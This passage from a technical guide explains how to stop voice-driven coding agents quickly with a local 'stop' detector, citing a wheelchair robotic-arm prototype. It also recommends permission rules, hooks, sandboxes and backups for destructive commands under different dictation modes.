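A spoken "stop" comes too late for a quick command such as `git restore .`. But removing a large folder or a group of cloud servers can take minutes, so stopping the command partway may save many of the files or servers, though it won't restore those already deleted.

Sending "stop" through the usual recognizer and language model adds delay, and a lost network connection can block the command. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) describes a prototype that controls a robotic arm on a wheelchair and avoids both problems. A small detector on the user's computer constantly listens for "stop" and "pause" and sends the command straight to the arm's controller.

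The arm stopped in all 20 trials. The median time from the end of the word to the last movement was 210 milliseconds. With only 20 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 15 percent. Lab members ran the tests, so the results don't show how well the detector works for wheelchair users in a noisy room.

A coding agent could use the same design. When the detector recognizes "stop", it should interrupt the running command and every program the command started, then prevent the agent from starting the next step. If "stop" reaches the agent only as another message, the agent may not read it until the command has finished.

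Suppose the user takes two seconds to notice a mistake and half a second to say "stop", and the detector takes another 0.2 seconds. A command that deletes 1,000 files a second will have removed 2,700 by then. If the user has a screen and keyboard, a key reserved for stopping would save some of that time and also work in a noisy room.

The detector can accept unclear speech as "stop", because after a false alarm the user usually only has to run the command again. Database migrations and cloud changes are exceptions, since an abrupt stop can leave them half finished. For those, the software should first request an orderly stop, which lets the program record what it has done. The user can then see what remains before deciding whether to continue.

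### Recommended setups

All three ways of using voice need an off-machine backup, credentials limited to the task, a sandbox that hides the rest of the computer, and a snapshot before each destructive command. The other settings depend on how likely the user is to see a mistake before the agent acts on it.

When dictation waits for the user to press Enter, auto mode is reasonable for everyday commands if the team adds ask rules for `git restore`, `git reset`, `git clean`, `git branch -D`, `rm` and `terraform destroy`. A hook should catch `find … -delete`, `DROP TABLE` and other destructive commands that simple rules miss. The approval prompt should show what the user will lose, and approving should require a different key from the one that sends the dictation. This adds little work because the user is at a screen.

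With automatic sending, the user may never read the transcript, so the protections have to work even if she hasn't. The team should use the same ask rules and hook, replace `rm` with a tool that moves files to the bin, and add a hard-deny rule against discarding uncommitted edits. It should avoid `bypassPermissions` mode outside an isolated container, and keep automatic sending off until snapshots and backups are set up.

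In a live conversation, the user may be away from the screen and hear only a short summary. The agent should therefore work in a separate clone or on staged files, with no credentials that can delete shared data or servers. It can edit and test freely there, but any destructive command outside that space should wait until the user can see what it would do and approve it with a key or another device. A local stop detector is most useful in live conversation, because the user may have no keyboard within reach.
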